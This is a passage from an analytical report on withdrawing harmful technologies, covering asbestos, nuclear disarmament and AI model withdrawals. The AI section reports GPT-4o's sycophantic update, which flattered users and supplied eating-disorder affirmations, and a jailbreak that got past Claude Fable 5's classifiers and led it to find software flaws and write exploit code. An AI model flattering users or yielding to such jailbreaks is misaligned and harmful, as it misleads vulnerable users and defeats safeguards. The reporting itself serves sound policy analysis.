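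Differences between countries fit this explanation. Canada, once a leading exporter, banned asbestos only in 2018, several years after its last mines closed. Italy and South Africa also banned it after mining had ended. The mines may have closed partly because other countries had stopped buying, so producers' interests and bans probably affect each other. Producers and their allies have also repeatedly blocked the listing of the most common form of asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. Listing would only require exporters to get the importing country's informed consent.

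But regulation can change what an industry wants. DuPont changed its position partly because it expected regulation, and carmakers wanted unleaded petrol because pollution rules had forced them to fit catalytic converters. A government that waits for industry to support a phase-out may therefore wait much longer than one that first makes the alternative profitable. Asbestos and CFCs also differ in whom they harm. Asbestos mostly harms workers, who fall ill decades later, whereas CFCs released in any country thin the ozone layer above every country. This cross-border harm may explain why CFCs got a treaty so quickly, but it can't be essential to a worldwide phase-out, because leaded petrol did much of its harm locally.

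Even a complete ban leaves asbestos in millions of roofs, pipes and walls. Careless removal releases fibres, so safety authorities often advise owners to leave undamaged material in place and keep a record of it. People who renovate or demolish those buildings will need that record for decades.

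## Nuclear weapons: what disarmament has and has not reversed

Every nuclear warhead belongs to a government that guards it closely and employs people who know how to take it apart. Dismantling a warhead is therefore fairly simple once its owner agrees, and governments have dismantled tens of thousands. Few governments have given up all their warheads, however, and the bomb material and the skills to build more can remain long after the warheads are gone.

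### The Baruch Plan

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made the harm of nuclear weapons plain while only the United States had them. This was an exception to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms become clear only after it has spread.

In March 1946 the US State Department published a proposal for preventing a nuclear arms race. It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the diplomat who led the committee behind it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the committee's advisers. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the drafting.

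The advisers thought that a ban policed by inspectors would fail if countries could still run their own nuclear industries. The same plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. They proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. A secret national plant would then break the rules whatever its purpose, so an inspector who found one would not need to work out what it was for.

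The authority would also spread its plants across several countries. A government could still seize those on its own territory, but it would need perhaps a year to make bombs with them, and its rivals would have similar plants.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, before settling the controls. It also refused to give up its veto.

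Either order left one side exposed. The Americans would have lost their advantage for nothing if they destroyed their bombs and the controls then failed, and the Soviets would have been stuck behind if they stopped their research and the Americans then kept their bombs. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, a chapter on historical precedents for governing AI, attribute the failure to mutual suspicion. A Soviet defector's evidence of spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, had deepened that suspicion in February 1946.

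The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Better diplomacy might not have helped, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and probably would not have let foreigners run Soviet mines.

### Warheads since the Cold War

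The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them Soviet or American. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026, about 83% fewer. Nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

That total includes warheads in very different states of readiness.

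| Status | Meaning | Estimate, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | On missiles, or at bases with the aircraft that would carry them | 4,012 |
| Stored | In the military stockpile, but kept apart from missiles and aircraft | About 5,700 |
| Retired | Out of military service, but still intact | About 2,400 |
| Dismantled | Taken apart, with the nuclear material removed | Not in the total |

Moving a warhead into storage is easy to reverse, because the armed forces can load it onto a missile again. Rebuilding a dismantled warhead takes longer, but the parts that are hardest to make usually survive. The United States keeps thousands of plutonium cores from dismantled weapons at a plant in Texas, and engineers could put some of them into new warheads.

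Highly enriched uranium is easier to get rid of than plutonium, because operators can dilute it into fuel for power stations. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes, officially equivalent to about 20,000 warheads, and sold the fuel to American utilities. Anyone who wanted to turn that fuel back into bomb material would need an enrichment plant. In 2000 Russia and the United States each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, but Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, when neither had made much progress.

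The long decline in warhead numbers may soon end. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, attribute the decline entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling retired warheads, at a pace that slows each year. The usable stockpile, which excludes retired warheads, rose by roughly 130 in 2025. Some of that rise reflects better information about Russia rather than new weapons, but China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026), France also plans to enlarge its arsenal and will stop publishing its size.

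New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had allowed Russia and the United States 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It didn't require either country to dismantle any warheads, so both could meet the limits by storing warheads that they can now redeploy.

Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discusses a reported informal understanding that neither Russia nor the United States would do anything drastic for six months. Russia offered to keep New START's main limits in place, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China says the other two should first make deep cuts to their much larger arsenals. The three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026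 and promised further talks but announced no limits. President Trump said, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," as quoted in Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

The loss of New START also makes it harder to see what Russia and the United States are doing with their nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda used to check their estimates against the numbers both countries declared under the treaty, but they no longer have current declarations.

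### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It completed six bombs during the 1980s and had begun a seventh. The bombs used the simple "gun" design of the Hiroshima bomb, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Each needed about 55 kilograms of uranium, which South Africa enriched at its own plant near Pretoria. Staff stored the front and rear halves of each bomb in separate vaults.

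The government never seems to have had a detailed plan for using the bombs in battle. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it meant to reveal the bombs to Western governments, and perhaps test one, hoping to frighten those governments into helping.

By 1989 this threat was fading. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and neighbouring Namibia was about to become independent. The bombs were also an obstacle to ending South Africa's isolation, and the new president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered the programme closed. Critics suspect he also didn't want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress.

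Technicians took South Africa's bombs apart one at a time in 1990 and 1991. They melted the uranium and returned it to the country's atomic energy corporation, destroyed the other sensitive parts, and later shredded most of the design documents. A retired physics professor audited the work for the government. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, promising not to have nuclear weapons, but President de Klerk didn't tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

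The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had to check the destruction of South African bombs that none of its inspectors had seen. It couldn't count them, so it concentrated on the uranium. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's daily operating records to estimate how much uranium it could have enriched, then compared this with what the country still had. Nobody had measured all of the plant's waste precisely, so the calculation had a margin of error. The inspectors also examined the former bomb factory and the surviving logs, interviewed staff, and watched workers disable two test shafts in the Kalahari desert. They found no sign that South Africa's account was incomplete.

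South Africa's disarmament is the best example of a complete nuclear recall, but it depended on unusual conditions. The country had only six bombs, a single plant had made all the uranium for them, and the government wanted inspectors to believe it. Inspectors reconstructing fifty years of Russian production would face a far larger margin of error. Even a 1% error in the 500 tonnes of uranium that Russia diluted would be five tonnes, enough for about 90 South African-type bombs.

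South Africa also kept its bomb uranium, and was still storing roughly 220 kilograms of it two decades later despite American requests to give it up. In 2007 armed intruders broke into the storage site and shot an employee, but they didn't reach the uranium.

Some of the expertise survived too. In the early 2000s a Pakistani-led smuggling network turned to South African engineering firms for enrichment equipment that Libya had ordered. Gerhard Wisser, a businessman whose company had supplied South Africa's own enrichment programme, pleaded guilty in 2007 to his part in the scheme.

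### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in three new countries besides Russia: about 1,900 warheads in Ukraine, about 1,400 in Kazakhstan and fewer than 100 in Belarus. All three agreed in 1992 to give them up, and the last ones left for Russia in 1996. In return, Ukraine received fuel for its power stations, American aid, and assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders.

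These transfers kept down the number of nuclear-armed states, but they didn't themselves dismantle any warheads, since Russia decided what to do with each one. It is unclear whether Ukraine could have used the weapons it gave up. Moscow held the launch codes and the authority to order an attack, and Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads, which need regular maintenance.

Those who think Ukraine had a real nuclear option argue that it physically held the weapons, which is most of what a determined government needs. A factory in Dnipro had built some of the Soviet Union's most powerful missiles, a company in Kharkiv made guidance systems, and Ukraine had many capable physicists. Some estimates suggest its engineers could have bypassed the codes within a year or two, or removed the nuclear material and built new weapons from it. They would probably have had to do this under sanctions,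 and perhaps under threat of Russian attack. Ukraine therefore probably gave up an expensive chance to become a nuclear power rather than a working deterrent.

The dispute took on practical importance when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Nobody knows whether Ukrainian bombs would have prevented this, but other governments can see that Russia broke its promise and Ukraine can't get its warheads back. Belarus has partly reversed its disarmament by agreeing to host Russian nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia is developing the infrastructure to deploy them there.

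Damage from nuclear testing remained in Kazakhstan after the warheads left. The Soviet Union had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests in the country's north-east, and people living nearby had breathed and eaten the fallout. The tests also left plutonium in tunnels where scavengers later searched for scrap metal. Kazakh, Russian and American teams worked until 2012, mostly in secret, to seal the plutonium in.

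### Can anyone uninvent the bomb?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the usual reason for doubting that disarmament could be permanent, which is that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They accepted that the physics would survive in textbooks, but argued that if nobody designed or built a bomb for perhaps two generations, everyone with practical experience would die without training a successor. A government that later wanted a bomb would then have to reinvent much of it instead of copying an old one.

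Part of their evidence is the history of Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, a collection that reprints the article, describes how badly the physicists underestimated the work. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. An early plan allowed for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimental physicists and their assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

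The worst surprise came in 1944, when the laboratory found that plutonium from reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for a gun design. They would have started the chain reaction early and made the bomb fizzle. The laboratory had to switch to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides at once. Its staff knew the principle, but they had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, shape an unfamiliar metal, and set off every part of the explosive shell almost simultaneously.

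MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs with up to a million lines of code, but they said the programs left out important physics and needed adjusting after each nuclear test. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual yield was within 25% of it. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of bomb design but couldn't.

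Designers had some reason to exaggerate. Their laboratories faced budget cuts and a possible test ban, and both looked more dangerous if the designers' skills were rare and impossible to write down. But what they said in the interviews is consistent with the history of Los Alamos, where nobody had that motive.

The record of later bomb programmes is harder to interpret. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that a spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch and detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. These delays suggest that documents alone weren't enough to build a bomb, but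 the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war. That might have taken much of the four years even with advice from all the Los Alamos scientists.

Better evidence appeared after the article. In the 2000s the United States wanted to refurbish an old warhead containing a secret material code-named Fogbank. It had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and had kept few records, and nearly everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The problem delayed the work by at least a year and added about $69 million to the cost. When engineers finally followed the old process, the result was faulty. They eventually found that the original recipe had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern suppliers removed. The first producers had never recorded this because they hadn't known it mattered.

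### How long a lapse would last

Fogbank can also be read as evidence against uninvention, because the engineers did recover the process. They had samples, some records and plenty of money, and above all they knew it had worked before. The scientists at Los Alamos had no such assurance about the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that later builders have this advantage, and that people can learn some of the relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or ordinary weapons work.

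They also concede that a government might find a quicker route to a crude bomb, and give South Africa, whose engineers took short cuts, as a partial example. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much outsiders could do. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons and gave them only unclassified information. They produced a credible design for an implosion bomb, the harder of the two types. However, they never had to build it or obtain any plutonium, and when they needed an experiment, laboratory staff supplied the likely result. Their success shows that newcomers could recover the design, but provides little evidence about the skills needed to manufacture it.

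Computer simulation has replaced some of the practice that designers used to get from testing. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but its laboratories still certify the stockpile, and in 2025 they completed the first bomb of a new variant. They check their programs against data from more than a thousand past tests. If the programs and data survived disarmament, a later generation would start far ahead of the scientists of 1943. But it would lack people who knew when to distrust the programs, a skill the designers said took years to learn. The American experience doesn't show how much this matters, because the laboratories have always employed designers.

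Industrial capacity can decay even while a country keeps its weapons. The United States closed its main factory for plutonium cores in 1989 and is still struggling to rebuild large-scale production. Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years late, and most of its test flights have failed. Kristensen and Korda blame Russia's delays on sanctions, poor industrial performance and the demands of the war in Ukraine. The loss of the Ukrainian factory that built Sarmat's predecessor may also have contributed.

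Losing the skills to build nuclear weapons would therefore probably delay rearmament by years rather than prevent it, and the delay would be shorter for a crude bomb than for a modern one. Even so, the delay would be valuable, since under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan a year's warning was supposed to be enough for other countries to respond.

A disarming state could lengthen the time it would need to rearm by removing more than its warheads. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) argues that a state has to dismantle the whole complex that produces the weapons. That complex includes factories, trained staff and arguably the institutions that employ them. South Africa dismantled most of its complex but kept the uranium, which was probably a mistake.

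### Fissile material as a control point

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Many governments decided they didn't want the bomb, often because an ally promised to defend them or because they had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those that did want it had to obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

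Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs, besides the will, to build nuclear weapons: fissile material, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in metals and electronics, money, capable institutions, and somewhere to build and test. Most industrial countries have nearly everything on the list except the fissile material. The United States spent over three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's budget on the plants that made it and only about 4% on Los Alamos. Wigner underestimated the difficulty of the design but correctly predicted that making the material would be a huge industrial task.

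The plants are also hard to hide. They need uranium ore, specialised equipment and many workers, and foreign intelligence agencies know what to look for. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, even South Africa's small, secret programme was well known to American intelligence. But other governments don't always act on such knowledge, and when they do, they don't always succeed. North Korea's efforts had been known for well over a decade before its first test in 2006.

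Secrecy about the science worked less well. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the physicist Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers a bomb, but some refused. When American fission articles later stopped appearing, Soviet physicists took this as confirmation that the work had military importance and pressed their government harder to act. After the war, American secrecy rules did little to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and officials used the rules to silence critics.

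### Comparing nuclear weapons with AI

In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. They suggested that this body inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain why computing power might be a useful means of controlling AI. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which officials can count and withhold. One company in Taiwan makes most of these chips, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can supply. Large data centres also use as much electricity as a city, so they are about as hard to hide as an enrichment plant.

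In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a model for AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling, so restrictions would become steadily harder to enforce. They would rather prepare society to withstand misuse. Aidinoff and Kaiser draw on nuclear history, mostly as a warning about excessive secrecy, but they think policymakers rely too much on single analogies such as the Manhattan Project.

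The disagreement is easier to resolve if chips and weights are kept apart.

| | Bomb material | Advanced AI chips | Weights of a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the largest models |
| Can a holder copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| How much does a user need? | Physics sets a minimum | Less each year for the same capability | One copy |
| Ordinary uses? | Few | Many | Many |

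Chips resemble uranium in the ways that matter most for slowing a technology down. They are scarce physical objects, and buyers can't make more from the ones they have. The resemblance weakens as training methods improve, because AI developers have repeatedly matched the previous year's best models with a fraction of the computing power. Bomb designers have also learned to use less material, but they can't make a bomb from a few grams of plutonium.

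Model weights are harder to account for than uranium. Inspectors could use South Africa's plant records to estimate how much uranium to look for, but no production record could show how many copies of a model exist. Controls on chips might delay the next powerful model, but they can't recall one whose weights have spread, because running a model usually takes far fewer chips than training it.

Tacit knowledge may matter for AI too, because training a very large model involves a lot of judgement that developers don't publish. But people take this skill with them when they change jobs, and thousands of engineers practise it every day, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on a long period in which nobody does the work.

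Nuclear weapons also had few commercial uses, while companies and their customers earn money from AI chips every day. Governments weigh even export controls, a much milder measure than international ownership, against trade. Kang reports that by November 2026 Trump had held off on tougher limits on China's access to advanced chips, indicating that they could worsen relations between the two countries.

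## AI models withdrawn from service by their developers or by government order

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw and recall it in one step, by no longer answering requests. OpenAI has done this twice with GPT-4o, a model that people around the world used through ChatGPT. It withdrew a faulty update in April 2025 and the model itself that August. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. (GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved later that year, doesn't count as a withdrawal because OpenAI never released it.)

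### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the version in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates by spring 2025. The update of 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an exchange from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

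Users noticed a problem with the tone of OpenAI's ChatGPT update almost immediately. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, publicly acknowledged it on 27 April, about two days after the update's release, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version the next day. Free users had the earlier version back by 29 April and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

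The fault came partly from how OpenAI trained the update. Late in training, developers typically score many of the model's answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" clicks. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so this score probably rewarded flattery. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update* reports that the combined changes also weakened the main score OpenAI had relied on.

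Before the full release, OpenAI had run the updated model on fixed sets of questions. It had also given the model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Both results looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but OpenAI gave their doubts too little weight, and it had no test specifically for sycophancy.

A drug trial can miss a harm because it includes too few people, but flattery from OpenAI's model was common enough that even a small group of users must have encountered plenty of it. A larger trial wouldn't have helped if OpenAI was mainly measuring whether users liked the answers, since flattery can make users like them more.

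OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the numerical results were good. It also planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try an update before its general release. These changes address the failure directly, but volunteers who like being flattered could still approve a sycophantic model.

The rollback removed the faulty version completely but couldn't undo the advice users had already received. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even four days of bad advice may have reached a very large number of them. There is no good estimate of how many acted on it.

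### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT the same day. It removed them to replace a confusing menu of models with a single system that chose the right one for each question, not because it had discovered a new harm.

Many users objected. Some had built work routines around GPT-4o, and others missed its warm tone or had come to treat it as a friend. Within about a day, Altman said paying subscribers could have it back. He later said that suddenly removing models users depended on for their work was a mistake, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

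The protests are evidence of dependence on one model, but it's hard to say how much. People who didn't mind the change had no reason to post about it. GPT-5 also made a poor first impression because the part of it that chose between models broke on launch day, so some users may have been complaining about the replacement rather than missing the original.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that could be several hundred thousand people. The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among users who could choose it, because it counts free users, who couldn't select it. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The retirement was incomplete, because software developers could still use versions of the model through a separate service.

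The six months between the two removals probably made the second one easier. Users had time to try newer models, and OpenAI had time to improve them. But a provider can't offer a long transition if a model is dangerous enough to need switching off immediately. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o contributed to suicides. OpenAI disputes the allegation. If a model does harm partly because people become attached to it, the users most at risk may also be those who most want to keep it.

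### Three days of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. When the company introduced the first one in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their systems before attackers found the flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 partners and later added about 40 American software companies.

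On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Both versions use the same underlying model, so anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

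Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. They told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up on a call about something else. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* repeats a Politico report that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

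The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding. The agency concluded that users could strip away Fable's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily and gave it 90 minutes to act.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The Commerce Department used export controls, on a legal basis that lawyers dispute, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without permission. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m.

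### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The government says it tried to avoid issuing an order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused to do either (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A White House official called the order "a last resort" after hours of pleading (NDTV, *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*). Another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

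In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic describes the same day differently, saying that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The company also says the government had explicitly approved the release. Anthropic had worked with US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. It had also said at launch that no safeguard could stop every jailbreak.

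These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amodei told officials that they had misunderstood a narrow problem. Someone who believed that would probably ask for evidence before shutting down a new product, and an official who thought the danger was urgent could easily take this as a refusal. The accounts also differ on how quickly Amodei responded. Officials say they were told he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls false. A person close to the company says Amodei joined the discussions about 75 minutes after officials first contacted him.

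Distrust also predated the order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Sacks denies that the earlier disputes had anything to do with the order.

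### Whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new

Officials thought the jailbreak gave the public access to a cyberweapon. They claimed, according to Fox Business, that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos 5's full hacking abilities through Fable. Sacks argued that such a bypass was serious almost by definition.

Anthropic examined Amazon's report and came to a much milder conclusion. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

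Anthropic's comparison is more specific than anything officials told reporters, but the company tested its own product and had much to gain from the result. The comparison also addresses only part of the government's concern. If weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, the report contains no evidence that attackers had gained a new ability. But the same method might have unlocked something more dangerous if somebody had kept trying. Anthropic says that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

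The dispute was harder to settle because the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published a draft scale from 0 to 4. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily someone could find the method. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools rates zero overall. Amazon's finding would probably rate zero if Anthropic's account is correct, but would rate near the top if the government's is.

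A jailbreak can also become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been dangerous, but today any security scanner can find it. Similarly, withdrawing a model protects people only from abilities that attackers can't easily get elsewhere.

Tom's Hardware mentions another possible reason for the order. According to the news site Semafor, the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might use its answers to train a rival model. Anthropic says officials never raised this during the talks about Fable. If the suspicion was right, the shutdown could have stopped the group from collecting more answers but not from using those it already had.

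### How Fable 5 returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Commerce Department first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter granting access, which also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Officials could name the organisations they trusted, so nobody had to check every user's nationality.

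The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, nearly 19 days after the shutdown. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and said it was setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

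Fable returned with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes Fable slightly less useful for some customers.

During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider such safeguards impossible, and Anthropic did not produce them. The government accepted a fix for one known jailbreak and better arrangements for handling future ones.

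### Why these withdrawals were fast

| | Release to detection | Detection to withdrawal | What the withdrawal left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 2 days | 1 day to begin, 2 to finish | Advice that users had already received |
| GPT-4o itself | No single harm prompted it | Removed after 15 months, restored within days, retired 6 months later | Users' attachment, and versions still open to developers |
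| Claude Fable 5 | 2 days at most | About 1 day after Jassy told the government | Answers from 3 days of use, and knowledge of the jailbreak |

Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of six years between the first report of a drug's side effect and the drug's first withdrawal, while OpenAI and Anthropic took days to withdraw their models. Part of the difference comes from the kind of harm. Users could see flattery in a single answer, and Amazon's researchers were looking for jailbreaks. A model that slowly made people worse at their jobs, or more dependent on it for company, might go unnoticed for as long as a drug that slowly damages the liver.

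The companies could also act quickly because each controlled its own service. Anthropic didn't have to trace batches or write to pharmacies, as a drugmaker might in a recall. It also sold Fable through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which took longer to reconnect than its own service, but it only had to coordinate with a handful of businesses.

Both companies also had a replacement for the model they withdrew. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic left Opus 4.8 and its other models running. A customer who lost Fable on Friday evening could use a slightly weaker model the same night, much as a patient who lost rofecoxib could take another painkiller.

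The order against Fable was fast partly because it was crude. Officials had first asked Anthropic to take Fable down for everyone, but their written order covered only foreign nationals. Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. If Anthropic had already verified its users, it could have obeyed the order and kept Fable available to many Americans. The drawback is that verification would require collecting identity documents from millions of people.

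Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, so it could search those records for anyone who had already used the jailbreak. Grünenthal had no comparable way to find everyone who had taken thalidomide. The records can help Anthropic block malicious users, but not delete code those users have already saved.

### What the shutdown cost customers

Most businesses probably lost little when Fable went offline. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that many organisations were still testing the model and most hadn't yet built it into their products. Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* reports that a research group at Ashoka University in India abandoned its plan to evaluate Fable on medical tasks and went back to Opus 4.8.

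Some press accounts made the disruption sound much worse. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* describes thousands of businesses suddenly losing their AI-powered systems, but the executive it quotes mainly discusses what could happen to a firm that depends on one provider. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, another executive says hundreds of millions of people were already using the technology in their work. That may be true of AI models in general, but Fable had been available for only three days.

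In the longer term, the withdrawal may reduce trust, especially outside the United States. The founder of an Indian legal software company told Mint that he expected American competitors to regain access first, which would put his team at a disadvantage. That is roughly what happened with Mythos 5. He couldn't have prevented it by choosing a more careful provider, because a foreign government made the decision.

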